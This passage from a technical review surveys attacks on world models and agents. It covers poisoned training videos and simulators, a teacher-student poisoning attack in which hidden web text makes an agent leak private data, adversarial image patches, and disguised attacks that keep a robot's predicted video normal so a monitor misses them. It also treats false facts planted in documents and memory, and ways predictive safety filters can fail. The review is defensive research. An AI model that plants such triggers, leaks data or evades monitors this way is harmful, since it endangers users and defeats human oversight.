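This also makes the videos hard to filter automatically. The team showed Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images and video, 90 videos in which the robot picked up the dangerous object. It labelled 60 of them correctly, including only one in ten of the videos with the fork. The safety filter supplied with Cosmos didn't stop the attack either, and also let through a direct request to pick up a handgun.

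The team produced corrupted videos but not a corrupted policy that would make a robot dangerous. The generated videos still contained impossible grasps and objects that appeared from nowhere, and the inverse dynamics model could not estimate actions reliably in the new scenes. The team concluded that today's models would need considerable engineering before this method could produce training data good enough for a policy. They suspect that a version of Cosmos with several camera views would have worked better.

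### A world that makes sense for only one action

The same team did complete an attack on a reinforcement learning policy trained with a world model as the simulator. The attacker alters a starting image, which also contains a trigger object, so that the model predicts normally if the agent takes the target action. After any sufficiently different action, the predictions become nonsense and the agent can no longer complete its task. As with Daze, the agent learns that only the target action keeps it in control, but here the attacker supplies images without changing the simulator's code or weights.

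The team trained policies inside DINO-WM on a navigation task with a wall, then tested them in the original environment. They altered 5% of the starting states and repeated the training with five random seeds. The poisoned policies did as well as clean ones without the trigger, but chose the target action far more often than clean ones when it was present. In the triggered example that the team illustrates, the agent ran into the bottom right corner instead of reaching its goal.

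R2-Dreamer was much harder to attack. Even when the starting image was pure noise, it predicted a believable sequence of events, so wrong actions led to another ordinary state instead of nonsense. The team had to add a term that steered wrong actions towards states to which the model's critic gave low values, and alter 25% of the starting states. On Reacher, the average distance from the target action then fell from 1.41 to 0.51 when the trigger was present, and the return without the trigger did not fall.

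The team also tried the attack on a version of Cosmos-Predict2.5 that predicts from robot actions, using real robot recordings. As intended, the predictions got worse the further the action was from the target. But the team didn't train a policy in that model, so the complete attack has been demonstrated only on small models and simple tasks.

### Poisoned websites and tools

Agents based on language models also learn from practice environments, such as websites and software tools. An attack on these environments corrupts the agent's policy through the training data they produce, rather than falsifying a prediction.

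Developers often have a strong "teacher" model work on websites or with tools, record what it does, and train a smaller "student" model to imitate the records. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri et al., 2025) considers an attacker who controls a page or tool the teacher uses. The attacker hides text there that instructs the teacher to send private information to the attacker's server. If the teacher obeys, its action enters the training data as an example of good work, even though the attacker never had access to the dataset.

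They tested this on τ-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, and WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites. In τ-Bench, 200 of 4,000 training examples contained the malicious action. After training, the student leaked data in 100% of tasks when the hidden text appeared again. In WebArena, 1,242 malicious examples out of about 54,000 were enough to produce a leak rate of 92%.

Even before the training, the hidden text worked in 17% of τ-Bench tasks and 41% of WebArena tasks. The poisoned data turned an occasional failure into a nearly certain one. Meanwhile, the student's success rate on its proper tasks rose from 23% to 44% in τ-Bench and from under 1% to 16% in WebArena, so a developer would see a clear improvement.

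Filtering the data removed only some of the poisoned examples. In WebArena, the best of four filters found 69% of them without flagging any clean ones, which would leave about 380. When Boisvert and colleagues put poisoned examples directly into the WebArena data, the smallest number that had any effect was 225, and 454 gave the attack a 99% success rate. The examples left after filtering might therefore still be enough for the attack to work, but the team did not train a student on the filtered data. In τ-Bench, the most sensitive filter found only 21% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged half of the clean ones.

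Further training on clean tasks did not remove the behaviour. Boisvert and colleagues took a τ-Bench student whose training data was 5% poisoned and trained it by reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks, rewarding it for each one it completed. Its task success rose from 35% to 45%, but it still leaked data in more than 99% of cases when the trigger appeared. The clean tasks did not contain the trigger, so nothing in this training discouraged the leak. The reward would not have discouraged it even if the trigger had been present, because an agent can send the data and still complete the task.

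## Misleading a world model while it plans

An attacker who cannot alter an agent's training data, weights or simulator can still corrupt its forecasts by changing what its camera captures. Every rollout then starts from the wrong latent state.

Attacks made during planning influence the agent's decision through its forecast but leave the model itself intact, so they are not poisoning in the strict sense. They also help researchers learn which parts of a forecast a decision depends on, because researchers can disturb one part without changing the model and see whether the action changes.

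### Reordering the best plans

An error in the scores matters only if it changes which plan ranks first. Suppose the hospital cart compares five plans at the junction, and a patch on the wall makes the ramp look drier and the corridor look partly blocked. The last column shows a different disturbance, which lowers every score by 5.

| Plan | Clean image | Image with patch | Every score lowered by 5 |
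|---|---|---|---|
| Take the corridor | 9.0 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Take the ramp | 2.4 | 5.9 | −2.6 |
| Wait at the junction | 0.0 | 0.0 | −5.0 |
| Return to the pharmacy | −1.0 | −1.0 | −6.0 |
| Drive into a parked bed | −20.0 | −20.0 | −25.0 |
| **Mean score** | −1.92 | −1.90 | −6.92 |
| **Chosen plan** | Corridor | Ramp | Corridor |

The patch moves the mean by only 0.02 but sends the cart down a ramp that is really worth 2.4 points instead of 9. The uniform error moves the mean by 5 but does not change the choice.

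TRAP, the patch attack that Duan and colleagues call a backdoor, targets the top of this ranking. The attacker prepares one fixed patch in advance, using the model's weights and recordings of a few episodes. The patch lowers the scores of the most promising parts of the rollouts. Two penalties discourage changes that raise scores or lower them more than necessary.

When Duan and colleagues removed the focus on high scores, the attack almost stopped working. By contrast, removing both penalties reduced the average loss of return only from 41.4% to 31.3%, in a test with fainter patches. The patch also changed the order of many rollouts, which a uniform drop in scores would not do. This new order is a side effect, because during its preparation TRAP lowers the scores of the best-scoring steps within each rollout without directly comparing one plan with another.

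The table shows the average loss of return with TRAP and with a random patch.

| Agent | Task | Random patch | TRAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | Hopper hop | 51.2% | 99.8% |
| TD-MPC2 | Cheetah run | 9.3% | 98.4% |
| TD-MPC2 | Walker walk | 1.9% | 92.4% |
| DreamerV3 | Cheetah run | −0.4% | 22.8% |
| DreamerV3 | Walker walk | −0.2% | 18.5% |
| DreamerV3 | Dog run | −0.3% | 9.8% |
| DreamerV3 | Humanoid walk | 3.1% | 69.8% |
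| DreamerV3 | Crafter, a survival game | −0.1% | 63.2% |
| DreamerV3 | Four Atari games | 90.4% to 151.8% | 93.3% to 164.5% |

The Atari results don't support the ranking explanation, because a random patch also ruined the agent's play in those games. Losses exceed 100% in Pong because its score can go negative. Duan and colleagues also report attack success rates of 77% to 100%, but they count an attack as successful whenever the episode's return is lower than the clean one. By that measure, a random patch that makes no difference on average still succeeds about half the time.

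The ranking explanation fits TD-MPC2 better than DreamerV3, which does not plan once deployed. *VIGOR* (2026) points out that an error from a false image spreads through DreamerV3's memory from one real step to the next, while in TD-MPC2 it can compound along the rollouts that the planner compares. This may be why TRAP did much more damage to TD-MPC2 on the two tasks that both agents attempted, although the agents also differ in other ways.

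For agents like DreamerV3, the latent state seems to be the weak point. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents of this family on 20 simulated control tasks, using separate attacks on the choice of action, the critic's estimate of future reward, the latent state, and the agreement between the predicted latent state and the one inferred from the image. Attacks on the last three could do as much damage as attacks on the choice of action. A deployed actor does not use the critic, so an attack on the critic's estimate can do harm only through the latent state that both networks share.

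### Whether a disturbance grows or fades

Duan and colleagues measured the gap between rollouts from patched images and rollouts from clean ones. It grew quickly over the first few steps and then stayed large. General bounds on rollout error allow for such growth, but they describe the worst case, and a disturbance can also die out.

In *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models*, Parmar (2026) altered a single observation and left all later ones clean. Parmar then divided the resulting error in the latent state by the error that a fresh disturbance of the same size causes in a model without memory. A ratio above 1 means that the model with memory has the larger error.

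In a small model with memory, the ratio was 2.26 after one step, 1.01 after two and 0.021 after five. A second version, which predicted without any observations after the first, started lower, at 0.65, but its error faded more slowly, and the ratio was still between 0.02 and 0.08 up to step 15. In a DreamerV3 checkpoint, the ratio was 0.026 after one step and below 0.001 after five.

Parmar calls such attacks "trajectory-persistent", which the paper defines as having a ratio well above 1 beyond the first step. None of the three models met that condition. The effect on reward was also tiny, at 0.0009 in a total of about −0.506. Further training on deliberately disturbed inputs cut the first-step ratio by 59.5%, to 0.92, but this reduction is in latent error, not in lost reward.

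These experiments are too small to settle how trained agents behave. The small model had random weights and took in only 32 numbers per observation, and small random weights tend to shrink a disturbance at every step. The DreamerV3 checkpoint was a debugging version that received synthetic observations. The results may also differ from TRAP's because the small model received clean observations after the disturbance, which could correct its latent state, whereas a planner's rollout receives no observations.

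The timing of a disturbance matters even if the latent error fades. Zhang and colleagues found that disturbances early in an episode, or at frequent intervals, were especially harmful. They suggest that an early error stays in the agent's memory. But an early disturbance could also leave the robot in a bad physical position, since a walker that has fallen over is still on the ground when the images return to normal.

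### Weak attacks and claims of robustness

An agent that withstands one attack may fail against a better-tuned version of it. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) automates the tuning. It searches over five existing methods of altering an agent's input images, along with settings such as how long each method runs. The search starts with settings that worked on similar tasks, and a language model then proposes changes based on the results.

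They compared this search with random search and with Claudini, an earlier automated method that they adapted from attacks on language models. The figures are average normalised reward losses for DreamerV3.

| Tasks | Random search | Claudini | WMAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 Atari games | 0.446 | 0.497 | 1.034 |
| 20 DeepMind Control tasks | 0.352 | 0.319 | 0.682 |

WMAttack found the most damaging attack on 42 of the 46 tasks. A developer who stopped at random search would have underestimated the average damage by about half. Relying on a single method would also have been risky, because the method that most often did best on Atari was not the one that did best on the control tasks. The search also found damaging attacks on other agents, including one on TD-MPC2 with a loss of 0.621.

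Part of WMAttack's advantage may come from searching longer, since it took about twice as long as random search on the control tasks. It could also vary the permitted size of the pixel changes, and its scoring formula has no penalty for larger changes, so some of the stronger attacks may be stronger only because they are more visible.

Guo and colleagues do not claim to certify any agent as robust. A search can prove that an agent is vulnerable by finding an attack, but it can also miss attacks that exist. A claim of robustness therefore means little unless it states how large the allowed changes were and how much effort went into looking for an attack. It should also cover attackers who know about the defences. Zhang and colleagues found that filters on the input image recovered little performance once the attack took the filters into account.

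### A normal prediction with a harmful action

World-action models use one network to predict upcoming video and to choose a robot's actions. A person or a program could inspect the predicted video as a safety check, but this works only if the video also goes wrong when the action does.

In *BadWAM*, Li, Yang and Wang (2026) tried to separate them. Their attacker intercepts the camera image and repeatedly queries the model with slightly altered versions, without needing its weights. One attack looks for the alteration that changes the robot's actions most. A stealthier one also penalises changes in the predicted video. The table shows success rates on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks.

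| Model | Clean | Random noise | Attack on actions | Stealthier attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts video and actions together | 98.1% | 71.0% | 61.5% | 63.0% |
| Predicts video first, then derives actions | 98.4% | 75.2% | 66.1% | 67.0% |

The stealthier attack does almost as much damage as the other one, but random noise of the same size accounts for most of the damage in both cases. The gain in stealth is also modest, with the average distance between the attacked and clean predictions falling from 14.01 to 13.04, about 7%. BadWAM therefore shows that these robots are fragile, but it is weak evidence that their predictions look normal while they fail. The attack would also be hard to use on a moving robot, because the prototype needed between 3 and 31 seconds for each new plan, depending on the number of queries.

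*SteerTrace* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, stronger attack. The attacker knows the model's weights, computes a single pattern of pixel changes in advance, and adds it to every camera image in every task. The pattern changes each pixel by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels, half of BadWAM's limit, and pushes the robot's arm in a direction the attacker chooses. Across eight models, success rates fell from at least 87% to between 0% and 11%. When held to the 4-level limit, BadWAM had about as little effect as random noise and hardly moved the arm in the chosen direction.

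Dai and colleagues also made a version that keeps the predicted video close to normal. They tested it on one model from 200 starting positions and compared each prediction with what the simulated robot then did. The arm ended up 13.3 centimetres from its normal position on average, but the predicted video showed only 14% of the visible change. In 93% of cases, the predicted video looked more like the normal movement than like the robot's actual movement. This version hid the change less well on RoboTwin, a set of two-armed tasks, where every model's prediction remained further from normal than it was under random noise.

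To find out how the attack affected the action, Dai and colleagues restored parts of each model's internal state to their clean values. In the five models that use the predicted future to choose an action, restoring the internal representation of that future removed 61% to 94% of the ordinary attack's effect on the arm. With the disguised attack, restoring the same representation removed only 9% to 15% of the effect in three of the five models, while restoring the representation of the current image removed 87% to 99%. An attack that has to leave the prediction alone can therefore affect the action in another way, although in the other two models it still worked mainly through the predicted future.

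Corrupting a model's predictions can also leave the agent's performance almost unchanged. Chen, Ji and Guo (2026), in *Attacking the Trusted Imagination*, corrupted the predicted future as much as they could and measured the effect on the task. LingBot-VA, a world-action model that keeps correcting its course from new images, succeeded 96.6% of the time under attack, compared with 97.8% before. The success rate of a planner that used another model's predictions to choose between candidate actions fell from 55% to 5%, although this was a single task with 20 runs per condition.

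LingBot-VA's resilience has limits. It is one of the two models that Dai and colleagues steered mainly through the predicted future, even when they disguised the attack. Chen and colleagues changed the prediction as much as possible, in any direction, while Dai and colleagues searched for the change that would move the arm. A policy can withstand the first kind of error and still be vulnerable to the second.

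A monitor that looks only at the predicted video can therefore miss an attack on the action. It would also need to check that the chosen action leads to the predicted future. According to *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models* (2026), most of these models stop using the prediction once they have produced the actions. One exception, the FFDC method, compares the prediction with incoming camera images and replans when the two no longer match. This comparison might reveal an arm that is 13 centimetres out of place, but only after the arm has started to move.

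## False retrieved facts and predictions by language models

Agents that work with websites, terminals and databases often use a language model as their predictor. The agent gives the model the current page and a possible click, command or purchase, and the model predicts the result. An attacker can corrupt this prediction by planting a false sentence in a document that the model reads before making it.

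### Predicting what a click would do

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Web Agents with World Models*, tested how well language models could predict the results of their actions. They gave four models a web page, an action and two possible next pages, one real and one with similar text. The models picked the real one 54.75% of the time on average, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. In a second test, GPT-4o chose the right action from ten options 53% of the time when given only the current page, and 73% when also given the result of each action. Because accurate predictions helped, the team trained a separate model to describe how an action would change the page.

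WebDreamer, which Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) presented in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, turns such forecasts into a planning loop:

1. A language model proposes several actions and discards the irrelevant ones.
2. The predictor describes in words how each remaining action would change the page.
3. A judge, also a language model, gives each predicted outcome 1 point if it completes the task, 0.5 if it is on track and 0 if it is wrong.
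4. The agent carries out the action with the highest average score, looks at the new page and starts again.

On 100 tasks on real websites, GPT-4o completed 37% with this loop and 26% without it. Gu and colleagues preferred forecasts to trial and error because an agent on a live website often cannot undo an action such as submitting an order.

Later systems use specialised predictors. Qwen-AgentWorld, a language model from June 2026, simulates seven kinds of computer work, including terminal commands. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) instead trains the agent itself to simulate consequences before it acts.

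A language model never has access to the complete state of a website or server. According to *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026), it predicts from a context c(s), which stands in for the state s and may consist of retrieved documents. Its forecast for an action a is sampled from P(· | c(s), a), so anyone who can write part of c(s) can influence the forecast.

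*R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent designed to look up tutorials for the software it is using and to draw on them for both its predicted outcomes and its scores. The team also asked three models to write complete plans for a sample of 40 tasks. Without tutorials, 50% to 65% of the plans matched the correct procedure, and with them 85% to 95% did. But the correct procedures also came from tutorials, so this test measures how closely a model follows its documents, and a model that followed a false tutorial could score just as well against that tutorial.

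### Injected instructions and false facts

An agent can reject an injected command such as "delete the backup" because the command didn't come from its user. A false statement such as "deleted backups remain recoverable for 30 days" is harder to reject because it doesn't conflict with the user's goal. An agent trying hard to protect the user's data will look up whether a deletion is reversible and then act on the wrong answer.

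*Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) shows two forms a false fact can take, using a task in which an agent has to click "True" if A is greater than B. The records give A = 2 and B = 3. One planted comment states that "A > B" has been verified as true. Another states that A denotes −2 and B denotes −3, which leads the agent to work out the wrong answer itself. Neither comment tells the agent what to click.

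### A database change planned from a tampered manual

Suppose a company asks an agent to free up space by removing an old customer table from a database. There is a 10% chance that some report still needs the table. Dropping (deleting) a table in this database is permanent, but an attacker with access to the company's manual has replaced the warning about this with "Dropped tables stay in the recovery area for 30 days."

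The agent retrieves the manual page and considers whether to drop the table immediately or copy it to another server first. It predicts the consequences of each action and picks the one with the better score. The score drops by 100 points for losing a table that someone needs, 2 for restoring one, and 5 for making the copy.

| Action | Forecast from the true manual | Forecast from the tampered manual |
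|---|---|---|
| Drop immediately | 10% chance of permanent loss: −10 | 10% chance of having to restore: −0.2 |
| Copy, then drop | Cost of copying, 10% chance of having to restore: −5.2 | The same: −5.2 |
| **Chosen action** | Copy, then drop | Drop immediately |

The false sentence alters only the predicted result of dropping the table immediately.

An instruction filter looks for text that directs the agent to do something its user didn't ask for, and this manual contains none. The user asked the agent to remove the table, and the dangerous command comes from the agent's own plan. The false sentence is also on topic and would be true of some other database products. It has the same form as a correct sentence about recovery, so a filter would need information about how this particular database works to tell them apart.

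Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, trained a small language model to compare a user's question with the retrieved text and flag text that tries to redirect the assistant. It caught 99.4% of the malicious texts in Rai's own test set and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the safe ones. But it flagged only 2 (0.7%) of 300 passages from PoisonedRAG, a 2024 attack that uses invented facts. Before this training, the model had flagged 14.3% of them, so learning to spot instructions apparently made it less sensitive to false facts. Rai concludes that a system exposed to false facts needs a separate check for factual consistency.

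### When the predictor lacks a fact

Specialised predictors can also be better at ignoring instructions than at getting the facts right. Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (*False Prophets*, 2026) gave Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's Code World Model 700 short terminal scripts that they expected to be hard to predict. They ran the same scripts on a real machine and counted how often the predicted output exactly matched the real output. The table shows four of their seven categories.

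| What makes the script hard to predict | Qwen-AgentWorld | Code World Model |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions planted in the script | 96% | 55% |
| Misleading names or structure | 91% | 31% |
| Recent changes to software | 41% | 9% |
| Dependence on the network, devices or current time | 5% | 11% |

The low figures overstate the danger, because an exact match is a strict test and no predictor could know the current time in advance. A wrong prediction about the time of day may also be harmless.

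A single missing fact can make a prediction wrong. One script used an option that exists only in recent versions of a common file tool. Both models predicted that the command would work, but it failed because the test machine had an older version. An agent might well look up such a detail in a manual, and a false entry there could cause the same error.

The models also predicted success too often. Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the correct exit code, a number that signals success or failure, for 97% of the scripts that ran normally but only 31% of the 13 that ended in an error. This could be a problem for any safety check that relies on such a model's predictions.

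### Poisoned documents

Research on poisoned documents began with question-answering systems. In PoisonedRAG, the attacker adds a few passages to a document collection so that the system retrieves them for a particular question and gives the attacker's answer. AgentPoison, another 2024 attack, poisons an agent's memory or knowledge base to change what the agent does. According to Rai, the attack often succeeded with only a small share of entries poisoned and left the agent's normal behaviour intact.

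Some newer work still measures answers. *ToxicRAG* (2026) counts an attack as successful if the model's answer presents the false fact as true, but not if the answer mentions the claim only to refute it.

In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) studied agents that test software for security flaws. These agents look up write-ups by security researchers, and the team planted write-ups that each contained a false claim about how a piece of software behaves, such as that it has a protection that doesn't exist. The attack counted as successful if the agent's strategy depended on that claim.

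The team tested Claude Opus 4.6 on false claims about 11 real software flaws. The model rejected the claims about three well-known flaws, including Log4Shell, that its training data covered thoroughly. It adopted the claims about seven flaws that became public after its training data ended. The remaining claim was about the database program Redis. An earlier model had adopted it, but Opus 4.6 had enough knowledge of Redis to reject it.

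Park and colleagues explain this pattern by what the agent can check the claim against. An agent rejects a claim that contradicts the files in front of it. If the files don't show whether the claim is true, the result depends on what the model learned in training. If neither the files nor the training helps the agent judge the claim, the agent adopts it.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is partly circular because the team used the observed adoption pattern to help decide which group a claim belonged to. In some tests they also removed correct write-ups that would have competed with the false one, so the 100% adoption rate applies to agents without a better source. None of the agents tried to settle a claim by checking the exact software version or running a test.

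This experiment comes close to testing a poisoned forecast, because a claim about how software behaves is a claim about its dynamics. However, Park and colleagues recorded the agents' strategies, not their predictions of what each action would do.

Documents can also mislead agents even when no attacker is involved. Coding agents read instruction files at the start of each session, and these files often aren't updated when the code changes. In an example from *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), an agent worked around an outdated line without correcting it, so later agents that reached the line would have to solve the same problem again.

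### False memories

An agent with long-term memory can keep using a false fact long after reading it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes how this can happen even when the text contains no instructions to the agent. For example, a document about a company's network might state that employees routinely re-enter their Wi-Fi password at a certain outside address, and the agent might store this as company policy. Repetition can also make a claim seem important enough to keep when the agent condenses its notes, for example if a document says in several places that two-factor authentication is optional.

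*Beyond Prompt Injection*, a post by Faizan for the security company Forcepoint in the summer of 2026, describes a travel assistant that reads a web page with hidden text naming a fake company as the official emergency booking provider. When the user's flight is cancelled a month later, the assistant recommends that company.

The hidden text also contains a command for the assistant to always recommend the provider, so the example combines a false fact with an injected instruction. Faizan calls the accompanying demonstration a concept. It is a short program that uses fixed rules instead of a language model as the agent. It makes the mechanism clear but cannot show how often a real attack would succeed.

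Researchers presented another memory attack, MINJA, at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. The attacker needs no access to the agent's memory and only sends the agent ordinary-looking queries. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reported on 9 August 2026 that more than 95% of attempts to plant a record succeeded, and that the attack as a whole worked more than 70% of the time. The tests covered GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. TechRadar also cites a January 2026 paper that describes the test conditions as idealised.

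### Finding out whether the forecast is to blame

None of these studies shows a false document changing a forecast and the forecast then changing an action.

| Work | False information | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | Passages in a document collection | Answers |
| *ToxicRAG* | Passages in a document collection | Answers |
| AgentPoison | Entries in memory or a knowledge base | Actions |
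| Park and colleagues | Security write-ups | Strategies |
| *Too Fast to Doubt?* | Comments beside a simple task | Actions (clicks) |
| MINJA | Memory records | Stored records and success of the attack |
| Faizan | Hidden text on a web page | Nothing; scripted demonstration |
| Imgrund and colleagues | No false documents, only difficult scripts | Predicted consequences |

A false document could also affect an agent without changing its forecasts. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separated the parts of an agent that operates desktop software. One language model proposes three actions, and a judge picks one, with or without forecasts. The table shows the success rates of Qwen3-VL-32B on 360 tasks, with up to 50 steps per task. All the tutorials were meant to be helpful.

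| Who reads the tutorial | Forecasts the judge sees | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | 47.4% |
| Judge | None | 47.9% |
| Proposer | None | 55.4% |
| Proposer and judge | None | 57.4% |
| Proposer and judge | Language model's description, one step ahead | 54.0% |
| Proposer and judge | Real screenshots, one step ahead | 57.5% |
| Proposer and judge | Real screenshots, three steps ahead | 58.0% |

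The tutorial helped mainly by improving the proposed actions. Once the proposer and judge had it, even perfect forecasts added almost nothing. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suspect that the gains Mei and colleagues reported came mostly from the tutorials and the judge, because Mei's team never tested a judge that had the tutorials but no forecasts.

A false tutorial might likewise cause harm by changing which actions the proposer suggests. In the database example, the proposer might never suggest making a copy, leaving the judge no safe option. But Nguyen and colleagues measured only whether the agent completed its task. Forecasts could add little to task success and still be important for avoiding rare, irreversible mistakes.

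An experiment could separate these effects as follows:

1. Set up the database task on a virtual machine that researchers can reset after each run.
2. Give the agent a fixed list of actions that includes making a copy, so that the manual cannot affect the options.
3. Show the tampered manual to the predictor only. Record its forecast, the judge's choice and the real result.
4. Repeat the test with the true manual, and then with the tampered manual shown only to the judge.
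5. Show the tampered manual to both, but replace the forecast with one based on the true manual. If the agent now makes the copy, the false forecast was necessary for the mistake. If it still drops the table immediately, the manual can mislead the judge directly.
6. Remove the fixed list and show the manual to the proposer, to see whether the safe option disappears.

The predictor would have to forecast what happens when someone later tries to restore the table. Predicting only the next screen would not be enough, because that screen looks the same after a permanent deletion as after a reversible one. Nguyen and colleagues save and reset a virtual machine to collect real screenshots up to three steps ahead, and researchers could use the same method to check such forecasts.

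The experiment needs to record both the forecast and the action, because agents don't always use the forecasts they get. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) cites an earlier finding that agents with access to a perfect simulator often failed to consult it or misused its results. An agent that made the right choice despite a tampered manual might have ignored a false forecast.

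### Checking sources and comparing documents

Faizan proposes scoring every memory for risk before the agent stores it. The score rises if the text contains an unfamiliar contact or a phrase such as "from now on", changes sensitive information such as payment details, or contradicts something already in memory. Internal wikis and official documentation count as low-risk sources, so the tampered database manual would start with a lower score. The contradiction check could still catch the false sentence, but only if the agent had already stored the correct one. Faizan reports no detection rates.

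Park and colleagues tested a defence in which they instructed the agent to separate the claims it could verify from those it couldn't. On five security challenges, this reduced the adoption of false claims from 100% to zero, or about zero in one case. The agent had other evidence, such as the program's source code. Without such evidence, it could label a claim as unverified but would not know whether it was true. Labelling the claim might be enough in the database example, because making a copy is safe whether or not the manual is correct. It would help less if every option depended on the doubtful claim.

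Comparing several documents also helped when at least one was correct. Park and colleagues call the reduction substantial but give no figure. The method failed when no correct document was available, which is most likely for new software and recently discovered flaws. Park and colleagues did not test an attacker who plants the same claim in several places.

Agreement between documents is good evidence only if they are independent. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of corrupting any one document, and the agent goes with the majority of three. If the documents are independent, the chance that at least two are corrupt is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. If all three copy the same manual, the chance is still 5%.

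A company could limit its agent to a few trusted sources, but Park and colleagues point out that this makes the agent less useful where it most needs fresh information. They recommend that the agent treat a plan as provisional if it depends mainly on a claim the agent can't verify, and then look for more evidence or ask a person.

The best evidence may come from the system itself. Imgrund and colleagues suggest letting the predictor look up details of the real machine, such as its operating system. The database agent could go further and create an empty table with the same settings, drop it and try to restore it. If the restore failed, the agent would have good reason to doubt the manual before it touched the customer table.

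## Safety checks that rely on predicted consequences

Suppose the hospital gives its cart a safety check that blocks any plan with more than a 10% predicted chance of a crash. An accurate model would predict a 30% chance on the wet ramp, so the check would block that route. The poisoned model falsely predicts 5%, which leads the planner to choose the ramp and the check to approve it.

The check doesn't help against this attack, because the planner prefers the ramp only when the predicted chance of a crash is below 9.4%, which is already within the 10% limit. A 3% limit would block the poisoned forecast and force the attacker to lower it further. The check is more useful if the attacker falsifies a different prediction. If the model exaggerated the points for a fast delivery but still predicted a 30% chance of a crash, the planner might choose the ramp, and the check would stop it.

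The July 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues describes four ways to make a predictive check approve a dangerous action:

- An attacker can hide an obstacle or falsify the robot's position, so that the check's rollout starts from the wrong present.
- An attacker can corrupt the dynamics, so that the rollout starts correctly but ends in the wrong place.
- An attacker can change the rule for what counts as harmful. The forecast is then accurate, but the check judges it by the wrong standard.
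- An attacker can make the model overconfident, so that the check approves situations it should treat as unknown.

Liu and colleagues use a hypothetical robot to illustrate how a safety check that relies on predictions can fail. A sticker near a glass door corrupts the robot's representation of the scene, the check predicts no obstacles for the next three seconds, and the robot moves into the door. They consider such a check stronger than a text filter because it can predict consequences, but it also depends on more parts that an attacker could corrupt.

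### What a predicted risk of 5% guarantees

Even without an attacker, small errors add up over a plan. If a model's error is at most 0.01 per step in total variation, its predicted chance of a crash within 20 steps can be wrong by up to 20 percentage points. A plan with a certified risk of 5% could have a true risk of up to 25%. The exact form of the accumulation bound lowers that limit to 23.2%.

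A hospital that wanted to guarantee a true risk of at most 10% could not approve any 20-step plan with this model, because the true risk could be as high as about 18% even if the predicted risk were zero. To guarantee that a plan with a predicted risk of 5% stayed within the 10% limit, the hospital would need a model with an error per step of about 0.0025 or less.

The poisoned ramp entry has an error of 0.25, so a one-step forecast of 5% guarantees only that the risk is at most 30%, which is the ramp's true risk. The guarantee still holds, but the hospital could use it only if it already knew the size of the false entry's error.

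### Predicted costs in the planner's own model

*SafeDreamer* (2023) added a safety cost to an agent of the Dreamer family. Its records contain a cost for each step as well as a reward, so a crash can count as harmful even if it earns points. Training repeats these steps:

1. Train the world model on a batch of records.
2. Encode the observations and let the actor generate rollouts from them.
3. Train one critic to estimate future reward and another to estimate future cost.
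4. Adjust the actor to earn more reward at an acceptable cost. A multiplier sets how heavily cost counts, and training adjusts it too.

Once trained, the agent either uses this actor or searches for a plan whose predicted reward and cost are both good. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) applies a similar idea to driving, using DreamerV3 to generate rollouts that include safety estimates. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a separate filter for the control policy's actions, but the filter learns only from the dynamics model's rollouts.

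None of these arrangements gives the safety check an independent prediction of the dynamics. If the model predicts that the cart will stop on the wet ramp, the cost critic learns to assign the ramp a low cost, and a separate filter learns to let the cart through. SafeDreamer's training loop partly remedies this by continuing to add real costs to its records. The cart could learn from repeated crashes that the ramp is dangerous, provided that the attacker could not alter the new records too.

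### Filters that ask whether failure is still avoidable

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) present a filter that intervenes before a robot reaches a state from which failure is unavoidable. For example, once a robot has yanked an open bag of sweets off a table, it may be too late to prevent a spill even though nothing has fallen out yet. The filter finds such states by adapting reachability analysis, a method from control engineering.

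1. Train a world model on varied recordings, including failures.
2. Train a classifier on images labelled safe or unsafe. Its output, the margin ℓ(z), is positive for a safe latent state z and negative for a failure.
3. Use the model's rollouts to learn a safety value V(z), along with a policy that avoids failure as well as possible.
4. Let the robot's ordinary policy act while V is positive. When V turns negative, hand control to the safety policy.

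For a model that predicts a single next state z′, the value satisfies V(z) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′)}. V is the smallest margin the robot will encounter if it acts to keep that margin as large as possible. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) uses the same definition for filters that take their constraints from language.

Suppose for simplicity that braking on the wet ramp always fails. The margin is 2 halfway down and −1 after a crash. An accurate model predicts that every action halfway down leads to a crash, so V = min{2, −1} = −1 and the filter keeps the cart off the ramp. A poisoned model predicts that braking leads to a safe stop with a margin of 0.5, so V = min{2, 0.5} = 0.5 and the filter lets the cart onto the ramp. The classifier could still detect a crash, but none of the poisoned model's rollouts of braking contains one.

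With uncorrupted models, the filter reduced safety failures by 63.6% compared with a policy learned by imitation. It also kept a real robot arm from spilling an open bag of Skittles, including when a person was steering the arm. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the robot is guaranteed to avoid failure only "in its representation of the world". They mention that a more cautious filter could use the worst of several predicted next states instead of the average. This would help with random outcomes that the model includes, but if the model leaves out the crash, none of the predicted states will show it.

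In these experiments, a person or an imitation policy chose the ordinary actions without using the filter's model. Corrupting that model would remove the protection but would not steer the robot toward a dangerous action. To cause harm, the attacker would have to mount a second attack or wait for the robot to make a mistake.

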